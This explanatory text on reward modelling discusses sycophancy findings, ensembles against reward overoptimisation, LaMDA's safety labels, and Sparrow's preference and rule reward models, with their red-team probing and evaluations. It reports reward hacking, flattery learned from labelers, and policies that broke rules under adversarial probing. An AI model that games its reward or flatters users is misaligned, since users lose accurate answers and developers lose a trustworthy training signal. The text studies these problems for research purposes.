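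Agreement with the user is harder to detect, because it has no simple measure like a word count. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. They used a language model to label the responses for features such as truthfulness, authority and agreement with the user's stated views, then tested which features predicted the human choices. Agreement was among the strongest predictors. They also had people and reward models compare two responses, one that corrected a user's misconception and one that endorsed it persuasively. The people and the reward models usually preferred the correction, but sometimes chose the persuasive falsehood.

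A reward model that prefers flattery because labelers did is predicting its data correctly, so this failure differs from the one in Gao and colleagues' curves. More comparisons of the same kind would teach it the preference more exactly, and a larger reward model would learn it too. Users' feedback can carry the same bias, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

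### Ensembles and their limit

The most common defence against a reward model's errors is to train several models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. The models are trained on the same comparisons but start from different random settings, so their scores should be similar for familiar responses and vary more for unfamiliar ones. Suppose three models score one response 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The first response has the higher average, 1.1 to 1.0. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second response higher, 0.9 to −0.5, and avoids the response that one model scored poorly. A milder version subtracts a penalty from the average, with a larger penalty when the scores vary more.

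*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested these rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong in some runs. The cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it in reinforcement learning without lowering performance. The KL penalty was therefore more useful here than in the 2022 experiment, where it was used alone.

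Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once a policy had moved away from that data. Ensembles rely on this disagreement, and they beat single models. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately, which is expensive, than when only the last stage of training differed. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because every member made the same mistake. If all three models in the example above had learned to reward length, a padded answer might score 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9, and the lowest score would still be high.

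In 2026, Aouad and colleagues still list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. Ensembles help with errors that differ from one model to the next. But biases towards length and flattery come from the comparisons that all the models share, so removing these biases takes different data or a different kind of score, such as separate ratings for correctness and verbosity.

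## How Sparrow's preference model and rule model are built

Sparrow is a research chatbot that answers questions in conversation and can search the web for evidence. *Building safer dialogue agents*, DeepMind's announcement of 22 September 2022, explains that dialogue systems can invent information, use discriminatory language and encourage unsafe behaviour, faults that the company wanted to reduce. DeepMind describes the technical work in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Like InstructGPT, Sparrow learned from people's choices between responses. DeepMind's researchers also wrote 23 rules for good conversation, asked raters about one rule at a time, and trained a second kind of reward model on the raters' answers.

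### LaMDA's merged safety label

Google had asked people about individual rules eight months earlier. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters and lists 22 kinds of content that their responses should never contain. The list has three headings. The first covers content that risks harm, such as investment advice or instructions for a violent assault. The second covers content that is unjust to particular groups, such as slurs, and the third covers misinformation and divisive opinions.

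Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the crowdworkers tried to make LaMDA violate a safety objective. Three other crowdworkers then judged whether each response violated each objective, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A response received a safety score of 1 if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective, and 0 otherwise.

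This last step discards most of what the crowdworkers recorded. A response that recommends a stock and one that calls for violence both score 0. The voting rule can also discard objections. If one crowdworker marks a response as medical advice, another marks it as misinformation, and the third finds nothing wrong, the response counts as safe even though two of the three objected to it, because each objective has at least two "no" answers.

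LaMDA learned to predict the merged score. For each user message, it generates several candidate responses, drops those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by quality. The parts of the quality score are combined only after prediction, by adding the predicted probabilities that a response is sensible, specific and interesting, with triple weight on sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the classifiers to pick 800,000 good turns of dialogue out of 2.5 million, and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. They did not use reinforcement learning.

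Fine-tuning considerably improved LaMDA's safety on average, while making the model larger without fine-tuning did little. But Thoppilan and colleagues call the single safety metric a key limitation, because it makes it hard for developers to separate the objectives or weight them differently. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* contrasts LaMDA with Sparrow on this point, noting that LaMDA's crowdworkers gave labels for individual rules, but Google did not use these per-rule labels when it reduced violations.

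### Writing the rules

Sparrow's rules break three broad aims (helpful, correct and harmless responses) into requirements that a rater can check by reading a conversation. The table groups some of these rules by subject.

| Subject | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Useful conversation | Answer the user's question, stay on topic, avoid repetition |
| Claims to be human | Do not claim a human identity, a body, feelings or opinions, and do not build a relationship with the user |
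| Expert advice | Do not give medical, financial or specific legal advice |
| Abuse | Do not threaten or insult people, attack their identity, use stereotypes or make sexually aggressive statements |
| Misinformation | Do not promote conspiracy theories |

DeepMind's researchers began with published work on the harms that language models might cause, and added to it after consulting experts. They then had to turn topics such as medical advice into rules that different raters would apply in the same way. To find weak wording, they played both the user and the chatbot, sometimes trying to follow a draft rule and sometimes trying to break it. The finished rule on legal advice, for example, forbids specific advice and requires the chatbot to suggest a lawyer, but allows it to answer general questions about the law.

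Because the rules are worded narrowly, raters don't have to speculate as they did when OpenAI asked whether responses were "potentially harmful", a question it dropped for that reason. A rater can decide whether a chatbot claimed to have a body without predicting what anyone will do with the answer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reproduces a conversation about the International Space Station in which Sparrow's response to a personal question begins "I'm a computer program, so I can't go anywhere!" This response plainly follows the rule against claiming a human identity.

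A precise rule can still be a bad one. A user with a legal problem may want the specific advice that Sparrow's rule forbids, and a rater who reports a violation reports only that the response broke the rule, not that it was unhelpful or harmful. DeepMind's researchers chose the rules without consulting the wider groups of people whom such a chatbot would affect. They present the list as a starting point for testing the method, which would also train a chatbot to follow a different list.

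### Picking the best response

The first rating task resembles InstructGPT's. A rater sees an unfinished dialogue that ends with a user message, reads several possible responses, and picks the best. The dialogue can then continue, with either the rater or a language model writing the next user message. DeepMind's researchers collected more comparisons as they trained new models, so later comparisons contained responses from better policies.

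Choosing one response gives less information than ranking them all. Picking one response out of four gives three pairwise comparisons, while one of InstructGPT's rankings of four gives six. But choosing is quicker, and the rater can go straight on with the conversation.

To produce a response with evidence, Sparrow writes a search query, receives a short passage from a web page found by Google Search, and bases its response on that passage. The rater sees the passage beside the response. In the comparisons designed to teach the use of evidence, raters saw four responses to the same message, two with evidence and two without. If raters pick a response with evidence, that suggests both that the message called for a search and that this response used its source better than the other response with evidence did.

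A rater who picks a response with evidence then judges whether it is plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant answer, and whether it is supported, meaning that the passage is enough to verify it. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall" is a plausible answer to a question about the tower's height, but a passage about its construction date does not support it. A rater who picks a response without evidence judges whether it should have had some.

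A rater who compares two fluent but unsourced answers about an unfamiliar subject can only guess which is right, and may pick the more confident one. When the answer comes with a source passage, the rater only has to check whether the passage supports it. This check doesn't establish that the passage is true, so a response can count as supported even when it quotes an unreliable page.

### Trying to break a rule

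In the second task, which DeepMind calls adversarial probing, each rater receives one rule and tries to make Sparrow break it in conversation. The rater then judges whether Sparrow broke the rule, on a five-point scale from definitely following it to definitely breaking it, with "unsure" in the middle.

Serious violations are rare, so OpenAI had few examples of most harms. Assigning each rater a rule in advance addresses this problem. LaMDA's crowdworkers also tried to provoke violations, but they chose which kind, and Thoppilan and colleagues report that most of them found common problems and missed rarer ones. A rater assigned only the rule on conspiracy theories will produce conversations about them, even if ordinary users seldom bring them up.

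Raters judge each dialogue on only one rule, although it may have broken several, whereas LaMDA's crowdworkers checked every response against the whole list. The rater who tried to break the rule also decides whether the attempt succeeded, and may be inclined to see success after spending ten minutes on it. Testing some rules also requires raters to draw out abusive text. DeepMind's researchers organised the work by rule to control what each rater would encounter, and surveyed raters to monitor their well-being.

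The rule reward model's dataset contains 14,576 probing dialogues, spread very unevenly across the rules. Raters gave 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or emotions but only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. Errors on the sexual aggression rule are hard to measure with so few ratings. If a tenth of them went into a test set, each mistake would change the measured accuracy by more than three percentage points.

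### The preference reward model

Sparrow's preference reward model starts from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained earlier in 2022. It takes a dialogue ending in one response and returns one number. DeepMind's researchers kept the model at full size, whereas OpenAI had used a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They froze the bottom 64 of its 80 layers and trained only the top 16.

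Freezing the layers saves memory as well as computation. The reward models and the policy all start from Chinchilla and leave its bottom 64 layers unchanged, so they can share one copy of those layers. Three separate reward models of this size would have 210 billion parameters in total, while three that share the frozen four fifths of Chinchilla would have about 98 billion.

With more than two responses in a comparison, the reward model needs a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that covers several options. This is the softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

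$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Here r_i is the score of response i, and P(i) is the predicted chance that a rater will pick it. With two responses, the formula gives the same probabilities as Bradley-Terry. It also cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

DeepMind's researchers added a distractor to each comparison, a response taken at random from elsewhere in the dataset that always counts as a losing option. If the user asked about volcanoes, the distractor might be about the rules of cricket. Without distractors, the reward model would be trained mostly on responses that at least attempt to answer the question, because a language model wrote all of them for that dialogue. It could then learn to reward good prose largely regardless of the user's message. The researchers found that distractors made the reward model better at detecting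 off-topic responses.

The researchers also changed how the model learns from comparisons in which every response is bad. In an ordinary comparison, the rater can only pick the least bad response, and training with the softmax would then raise its score. The researchers therefore added a phantom option, which has no text and a score fixed at 0, and treated it as the rater's choice. If four bad responses score 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the predicted probability of the phantom option is 0.15 and the penalty is 1.87, leaving out the distractor. If training lowers all four scores by 1, the probability rises to 0.33 and the penalty falls to 1.11. Training therefore pushes the scores of bad responses below 0. The phantom option sets the model's zero point during training, whereas OpenAI set InstructGPT's afterwards.

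The complete loss for one comparison has three terms. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(c) \;+\; \lambda_1 L_{\text{sp}} \;+\; \lambda_2\, \bar{r}^{\,2}$$

where c is the option that the rater chose, r̄ is the average of the scores in the comparison, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the rater's choice a low probability. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* prints this log-likelihood term without its minus sign. Minimising the printed formula would lower the probability of the rater's choice, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

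The second term, L_sp, trains the model to predict whether a response is both supported and plausible. If the model assigns this a probability q, the penalty is −log q when the rater said yes to both and −log(1 − q) otherwise. The method comes from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that supported its answers with quotations. A rater's choice of a response could reflect its style, length or accuracy, so the extra label trains the model more directly to assess evidence. The same layers predict this label and produce the preference score, but the prediction isn't added to the reward as a separate score.

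The third term centres the scores by penalising the square of their average, which pulls the scores in each comparison towards 0. The first term doesn't do this in an ordinary comparison. Like Bradley-Terry, the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores for one prompt could drift far above those for another. When every response is bad, the phantom option pushes all the real scores down and the third term pulls them back up. The weight λ₂ limits how far they can fall.

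During reinforcement learning, DeepMind's researchers used two preference reward models, one of them trained only on responses without evidence. They say that using both helped, but they report no experiment comparing the pair with a single model. One possible reason is that raters like to see a source, so a model trained on mixed comparisons may learn to reward a quotation whatever it contains. A model that has never seen evidence cannot learn this shortcut. The pair may also help because it is a small ensemble, though its members differ in their training data as well as their random starting points. Without a comparison, there is no way to tell whether either explanation is right.

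### The rule reward model

DeepMind's researchers trained one classifier to detect violations of all 23 rules. It is another copy of Chinchilla. Its input contains the dialogue, the text of one rule and a question about whether Sparrow followed that rule, and it answers "Yes" or "No". With a separate classifier for each rule, the one for sexual aggression would have had 284 training examples, and only some of them would have contained a violation.

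The model needs no new output layer because it already produces a probability for every possible next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" has 0.68, their total is 0.80 and the share for "Yes" is 0.15, so the classifier estimates a 15% chance that Sparrow followed the rule. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this score. Its text defines the score as the probability of a violation, but in the question put to the classifier and in the reward formula, a high value means the rule was followed. Each probability is 1 minus the other, but anyone who rebuilds the system has to use the probability that the rule was followed, since the other would reward violations.

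Because the rule is part of the input, the classifier can use what it learns about one rule when it judges another. Threats, insults and sexually aggressive statements have features in common, so several hundred examples of one should help with the others. The classifier also draws on Chinchilla's pretraining, in which the model learned the meanings of words such as "investment" and "conspiracy". A developer could write a new rule and try it without retraining the classifier, though the results would need checking against human ratings.

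DeepMind's researchers turned the five-point ratings into training labels by merging the two "follow" ratings into "Yes" and the two "break" ratings into "No", and discarding the dialogues marked "unsure". This keeps the task simple, but the labels don't distinguish probable violations from definite ones, and the classifier never trains on the cases that raters found hardest.

In the probing data, each rater talks about the rule they received, so the classifier almost never sees a conversation about investments paired with the rule on stereotypes. It could learn to recognise bad behaviour in the dialogue and ignore the text of the rule. The researchers prevented this by training on each batch of dialogues twice, once with the original rules and once with the rules shuffled among the dialogues. They labelled every shuffled pair as one in which Sparrow followed the rule. A dialogue in which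 Sparrow recommended a stock therefore appears once with the rule on financial advice and the answer "No", and once with some other rule and the answer "Yes", so the classifier has to use the text of the rule to get both right.

Shuffling assumes that a conversation aimed at one rule seldom breaks another. This is reasonable for the rules against financial advice and threats, but less safe for the rules against claiming to be human, because a chatbot that describes its childhood and its love for the user probably breaks several of them at once. The shuffled copy then has the wrong label. The rule against claiming feelings has more ratings than any rare rule, so such overlaps may not be unusual. The shuffled copies also halve the proportion of violations in the training data, which may make the classifier less likely to report one.

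A reward that checks many rules could require a lot of computation, since the classifier has to answer a separate question for each. Putting the dialogue before the rule reduces this computation, because the input for every rule then begins with the same text, called a shared prefix. A language model of this type processes text from left to right, so it can store its calculations for the prefix and reuse them for each rule. If a dialogue has 500 tokens and each rule with its question has 50, scoring 23 rules separately means processing 12,650 tokens. With a stored prefix, the total is 1,650. LaMDA saved computation in the same way on a smaller scale, since after generating a response it needed only a few more tokens to predict each quality rating.

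The rule score covers Sparrow's whole side of the dialogue because raters judged all of it together. The classifier therefore has no labels showing which turn broke a rule, which can weaken the training signal in long conversations. If Sparrow claims to be in love in its first response, the dialogue breaks the rule against such claims whatever Sparrow writes in its fourth, so a good fourth response scores hardly higher on that rule than a bad one.

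### One dialogue through both models

In the probing task, a rater with the legal-advice rule might try to provoke a violation by posing as a tenant whose heating has been broken for three weeks and asking whether they can stop paying rent. Suppose Sparrow tells them to withhold the rent until the landlord repairs the heating. The rater marks the dialogue "definitely break", the same rating as in the paper's example of a broken legal-advice rule. The dialogue enters the rule reward model's data with the answer "No". A shuffled copy pairs the dialogue with a different rule, such as the one on conspiracy theories, and the answer "Yes".

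The same message could also appear in the preference task, where the rater sees four responses. Response A advises withholding rent and quotes a web page about landlords' duty to make repairs. Response B quotes the same page, explains the duty in general terms and suggests asking a lawyer. Response C gives B's explanation without a source, and Response D declines to help. For training, the method adds a distractor, such as a recipe for lentil soup.

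If the preference reward model scores these options 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.5, it predicts a 49% chance that the rater will pick A. The rater picks A because it answers the question directly. The first term of the loss is 0.71, and training raises A's score relative to the others. The rater also marks A as plausible but not supported, since a duty to repair the heating doesn't show that a tenant may stop paying. The second term therefore trains the model to predict that A fails the evidence test, even though the rater preferred it.

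After training, the two kinds of model might score the four responses as follows. The numbers are invented, but the rules typically produce this kind of conflict between scores.

| Response | Preference score | Probability that the legal-advice rule was followed |
|---|---|---|
| A: withhold the rent, with a source | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| B: general explanation, with a source | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| C: general explanation, no source | 0.1 | 0.88 |
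| D: refusal | −0.5 | 0.98 |

A has by far the highest preference score but the lowest rule score. A single-score reward model trained on the rater's choice would have learned only that A was better. With separate scores, a developer can still see the objection to A and decide how much it should count when combining the scores into a reward. The rule score alone would also be a poor guide, because it is highest for the refusal, which says almost nothing and so breaks almost no prohibitions. Only the preference score rewards the policy for answering the tenant.

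## What Sparrow's experiments showed

Separate rules could help at several stages. Raters might agree more about a narrow question than a broad one, a classifier might learn more from their answers, and a policy trained against that classifier might break fewer rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports experiments on all of these. But it directly compares specific rules with a general one only for the raters and the classifier, because DeepMind's researchers never trained a policy against the general-rule classifier.

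### One rule at a time, or harm in general

For this comparison, the researchers collected 1,078 dialogues with a prompted baseline, Chinchilla with a written prompt demonstrating good behaviour and no further training. In 538 dialogues, each rater tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the other 540, raters tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, and their instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot either its usual prompt or a less safe one that made violations easier to provoke. Two raters then independently judged each dialogue against each rule, including the general one. To avoid fatigue, no rater checked a dialogue against more than five rules.

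Raters given a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than raters given the general rule. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which raters with the general rule seldom seemed to think of, although it was on their list. This supports DeepMind's practice of assigning specific rules to raters.

Agreement between raters is harder to measure, because most dialogues break no rule. Two raters who mark nearly everything as acceptable will usually agree even if they read nothing. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement that chance would produce, D_e:

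$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If raters mark 20% of dialogues as violations, two random answers differ 32% of the time. An alpha of 0.53 then means raters differ on 15% of dialogues, and an alpha of 0.37 means they differ on 20%.

The researchers merged the ratings on specific rules into one answer, whether the dialogue broke any specific harm rule. Agreement on this answer had an alpha of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59), compared with 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for the general harm rule on the same dialogues. Agreement was therefore better with specific rules but still modest, and it was low for subtle rules such as the one against microaggressions. Because of the five-rule limit, the merged answer probably draws on several people's ratings, while each answer about general harm comes from one person. The experiment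 doesn't show how much this affected the result.

### Testing the classifier comparison

The researchers then trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 dialogues from the specific-rule group (about 377) and tested them on the other 161. Both classifiers had to detect whether a dialogue broke any rule, and a rule counted as broken if either rater said so. The general classifier learned from one label per dialogue, safe or unsafe. The rule reward model learned from the ratings on individual rules. At test time it estimated the probability that each rule was broken, and the researchers used the highest.

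They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a classifier gives a higher violation score to a random dialogue that breaks a rule than to a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Rule reward model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 377 dialogues) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
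| Half (about 188 dialogues) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With half the dialogues, the rule reward model still did better than the general classifier did with all of them.

But the two classifiers also differ in how they produce their answers. The rule reward model answers in text and so draws on Chinchilla's pretraining. The general classifier has a linear head, a new output layer that has to learn its task from the training dialogues alone. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) measured the effect of this difference on eight language tasks by fine-tuning the same model with a head and with a prompt, then calculating how many extra examples the head needed to reach the same accuracy. The head needed about 750 more examples on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and between 90 and 3,500 more on six other tasks. On the remaining task, the head did better.

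In the Sparrow experiment, the rule reward model's advantage was equivalent to at least 188 extra training dialogues. Le Scao and Rush's results suggest that the answer format alone could account for an advantage of that size, though they used a model about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla, so their numbers may not carry over. The researchers could have tested this simply by using a text-based classifier to predict whether Sparrow broke any rule at all.

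The rule reward model also had more labels to learn from. A dialogue rated on 15 rules gives it 15 labels, while the general classifier gets one. The extra labels are a real benefit of asking about rules separately, but collecting them takes more rating time, and in DeepMind's usual procedure raters don't check every dialogue against every rule. The comparison therefore shows that the rule reward model needs fewer dialogues, but it doesn't show that the model needs less human work.

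The test set is also small, at 161 dialogues. If a third of them were violations, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.04, half the gap between 0.85 and 0.77. Together, the results are fair evidence that DeepMind's whole method beats a plain safety classifier, but they only weakly support the rules as the reason.

Later work suggests that a general principle can be more effective than this experiment implies. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model that followed one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Crowdworkers found the resulting policy almost as harmless as one trained with principles about particular harms. More detailed principles still gave finer control, and only the largest models generalised well from the short one. *C3AI* (2025) found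 better results with principles that discourage particular behaviour, possibly because it fine-tuned a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The paper itself suggests that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract aims.

### Harms that no specific rule covered

The general rule also turned up problems that the specific rules had missed. The researchers searched the dialogues in which raters had probed the general rule (the paper gives their number as 540 in one place and 566 in another). They picked out 36 that raters had marked as harmful in general but that at most one of the two later raters had marked as breaking a specific rule. One of the paper's authors confirmed new kinds of harm in 19 of them.

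Some of the 19 were more serious than most of what the rules forbid. Five involved advice on killing or poisoning people, three involved advice on suicide, and in two the chatbot failed to refer a suicidal person to a helpline. In another, the chatbot claimed to know a husband's recent Google searches and made some up. Not every case was clearly new, since the list includes racially motivated slander, which the rule against identity attacks seems to cover. But only the 36 selected dialogues were checked this way, so the full set may contain more.

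A list of specific rules covers only what its writers thought of, and Sparrow's list had no rule against giving advice on poisoning people. The general rule helps find such gaps, even though raters agree less about it. Each gap can then become a new specific rule.

### How often people broke and preferred Sparrow

The main evaluation used both rating tasks. In the probing task, raters got Sparrow to break the assigned rule in 8% of dialogues. DeepMind reports that the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. The 8% figure is for the policy trained with reinforcement learning, which also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses.

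Ordinary users, who don't try to make Sparrow break a rule, would probably see fewer violations. But the figure also misses some violations, because the evaluation covered only 18 of the 23 rules. It omitted the general one, so a dialogue containing advice on poisons could count as following the rules. Raters also judged their own attempts, and their standards could be strict. In one published dialogue, a rater asked repeatedly about a sore eye. Sparrow listed possible causes, said that it wasn't a doctor and recommended seeing one, but the rater still marked the dialogue "probably break".

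For the preference task, raters chose among three responses to the same message: one from the model being tested, one from the prompted baseline without search, and one from the same baseline when it had to search. Half of the 200 test messages were questions from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit requests for simple explanations, and half were factual questions that people had put to Sparrow. Sparrow had the best combination of a high preference rate and a low violation rate among the models in the main comparison. Selecting one of several generated responses raised the preference rate for every type of model, with or without reinforcement learning.

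Raters agreed on the preferred response 67% of the time, leaving out ties, with an alpha of 0.44. The researchers call this fairly low, but it is close to OpenAI's result for InstructGPT, where labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.45. Sparrow's raters had three options, so they were less likely to agree by chance.

### What each reward contributed

To test what the rule reward added, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of a system. They turned off search and response selection and trained several policies from Chinchilla. Some policies used the preference reward alone and others used the preference and rule rewards together. The researchers also varied whether training included adversarial dialogues. These dialogues came from human probing and from questions that Chinchilla generated when prompted for, say, a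 list of medical or legal questions.

Training on the preference reward alone made people like the responses much more, but also made the policy break more rules than the prompted baseline. The rule reward and the adversarial dialogues each lowered the violation rate. Using both lowered it most, and people still clearly preferred the resulting policy to the baseline.

The preference-only result is the paper's strongest evidence for a separate rule reward, because it shows that a score built only from people's choices can push a policy towards behaviour its developers have forbidden. However, the adversarial dialogues helped even without the rule reward, which suggests that the preference reward model had learned to penalise some rule-breaking. The policy may have needed more difficult conversations to incur those penalties. Developers who see a policy misbehave under attack should therefore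 check its training prompts as well as its reward.

### Evidence and correctness

Raters judged 78% of the answers Sparrow gave with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. The table shows the results on turns where raters thought the answer needed evidence.

| Model | Gave evidence | Supported and plausible, when it gave evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted baseline, always searches | 100% | 61% |
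| Prompted baseline, chooses when to search | 70% | 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84% | 57% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 91% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 87% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 84% | 78% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing among responses, which raised the supervised model from 57% to 76%, two points below Sparrow. The paper describes its margins of error as 90% confidence intervals, but the 2.8-point margin for Sparrow is one standard error for 220 answers. A 90% interval would be about ±4.6 points, so the two-point difference could easily be chance.

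The 78% also excludes answers without evidence, and Sparrow gave evidence on only 84% of the turns that needed it. It therefore gave supported answers on about 66% of those turns (78% of 84%), compared with 69% for the supervised model with selection. DeepMind's announcement nevertheless presents 78% as the rate for factual questions generally. Some of Sparrow's omissions were reasonable, such as declining a medical question, and raters changed their minds about half of the omissions after reading the response.

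Some of the authors also checked the accuracy of 200 ordinary conversations, half with Sparrow and half with the baseline without search. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers as true or mostly true. 63% of Sparrow's answers were rated fully true, compared with 44% of the baseline's. The authors could probably tell the models apart, because only Sparrow showed sources. They also warn that it is easy to find questions Sparrow gets wrong.

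### Rules that training did not help with

Sparrow resisted attacks on most rules better than the baselines did, but it showed no improvement on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions, or insults. DeepMind's researchers suggest that the causes may have been persuasive search results, too little rule data, and preference raters who had never learned the rules.

Search results may explain some of these failures. In one published dialogue, a user asks how to sue someone for slapping them. Sparrow quotes a legal website, says the user can sue for battery and explains how to seek damages for emotional distress. In another, Sparrow declines several times to say whether men drive better than women, then repeats an article's claim that men are better at parking. The preference reward model gives higher scores to answers with clear support, so a convincing source can raise the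 score of an answer that breaks a rule. But this doesn't fully explain the pattern. The researchers also mention financial topics here, though financial advice isn't among the five failures, and an insult doesn't usually need a source.

The shortage of data is a poor explanation for why the rules on medical and legal advice are on the list of failures. They had 1,168 and 1,022 ratings, more than the rules on financial advice (1,013) and conspiracy theories (734), which are not on the list. Legal advice had only about 80 violations (8% of its ratings), which helps to explain its failure. But medical advice had over 200, compared with about 160 for financial advice. The rules on stereotypes, microaggressions and insults had only 515 to 562 ratings each, but the rule against threats had 517 and isn't on the list either.

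Many preference raters had never done either rule task, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke a rule. In the ablation, the preference reward alone increased rule-breaking, which supports this explanation. The raters' unfamiliarity with the rules would matter most where people want an answer the rules forbid, as they often do with medical and legal questions.

Disagreement between raters may also have played a part, particularly for microaggressions. The raters were UK residents with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% were white. A group with more experience of microaggressions might have noticed different ones. The researchers did not test any of these explanations separately. Repeating the probes for the five rules with search turned off would show how much the web pages contributed.

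### Bias across many answers

Every Sparrow rule applies to one dialogue at a time. A chatbot could follow the rule on stereotypes in each conversation and still hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists. The researchers tested for this kind of pattern with sets of questions that have a stereotypical and a non-stereotypical answer. Their bias score is

$$s = 2\,\frac{M_{\text{SR}}}{M_{\text{SR}} + M_{\text{SC}}} - 1$$

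where M_SR is the number of answers that reinforce a stereotype and M_SC the number that challenge one. A score of 1 means that every such answer reinforces a stereotype, and 0 means an even balance.

Winogender tests how a model interprets pronouns in sentences about people's occupations. In one of the paper's examples of this kind of question, the model has to say who "she" is in "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car". The bias score rose from 0.06 for the prompted baseline to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On a balanced set of questions, this means the accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical answers widened from 6 to 10 percentage points. On the harder part of Winobias, a similar dataset, the gap was about 36 points before and after training.

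BBQ, a question-answering dataset about social groups, includes ambiguous questions for which the right answer is "I don't know". For these, the researchers multiply the bias score s by the share of questions that the model answers anyway. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance.

Sparrow's accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65%, so it gave an answer to 35% of them instead of 13%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives a value for s of about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. In 1,000 questions, that would be about 90 stereotypical and 40 non-stereotypical answers before training, and 225 and 125 after. Sparrow's answers were therefore slightly less one-sided after training, but it gave far more of them. These figures are rough because they use averages over several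 categories, but they are consistent with the researchers' view that much of the increase came from fewer "I don't know" answers.

A rule against guessing could reduce this part of the problem, since a rater can recognise an unjustified answer in a single reply. But it would not reveal which group the guesses tend to favour, because that pattern, like the gap on Winogender, can only be found by counting over many replies. The scores also don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the bias, because the baseline answered "I don't know" to every BBQ question until the researchers added five worked examples to its prompt.

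### The missing single-score comparison

DeepMind's ablation compares a policy that has a rule reward with one that doesn't. The policy with the rule reward benefits from thousands of extra human judgements as well as from a separate score. Either could explain its lower violation rate, because the researchers did not train a single-score reward model on the same preference and rule data for comparison.

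Bai and colleagues had already merged comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness into one score at Anthropic, and their policy became too cautious. But they used different data, models and instructions, so their result doesn't show how a single score would have worked for Sparrow. Merging Sparrow's data would also take some work, because the preference data compare responses to the same message, while the rule ratings cover whole dialogues on different subjects. The policy could write new responses to the messages in the probing dialogues, and raters who can see the rules could compare those responses.

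If a policy trained that way matched Sparrow on both measures, the extra judgements would be the more likely explanation for Sparrow's results. Even then, separate scores would let developers change how much each rule counts after collecting the ratings, as *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* points out.

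## How several scores are combined into one reward

Reinforcement learning raises one number, and best-of-n selection ranks responses by one number, so developers who keep several scores still have to combine them in the end. Researchers call this step aggregation. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. If safety has twice the weight of helpfulness, two extra points of helpfulness always make up for one lost point of safety, even when the response is already very unsafe. Developers can choose the weights by hand or learn them from data, as with some attribute reward models. Most rubric rewards are also weighted sums. The alternatives are mostly designed to prevent an excellent score on one quality from hiding a terrible score on another.

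### How Sparrow chooses a response

Sparrow has one formula for choosing among finished responses and another for training. To choose, it generates eight responses to the user's message. Four use no evidence, and the other four each use one of the results from two web searches. The preference reward model that has seen evidence and the rule reward model score all eight, and the user sees the response with the highest value of

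$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(R_{\text{pr}} - \bar{R}_{\text{pr}}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here R_pr is the preference score, and the bar marks its average on a validation set. The sigmoid is therefore the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this response to one with an average score. R_rule_i is the estimated probability that Sparrow followed rule i, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities over all n = 23 rules.

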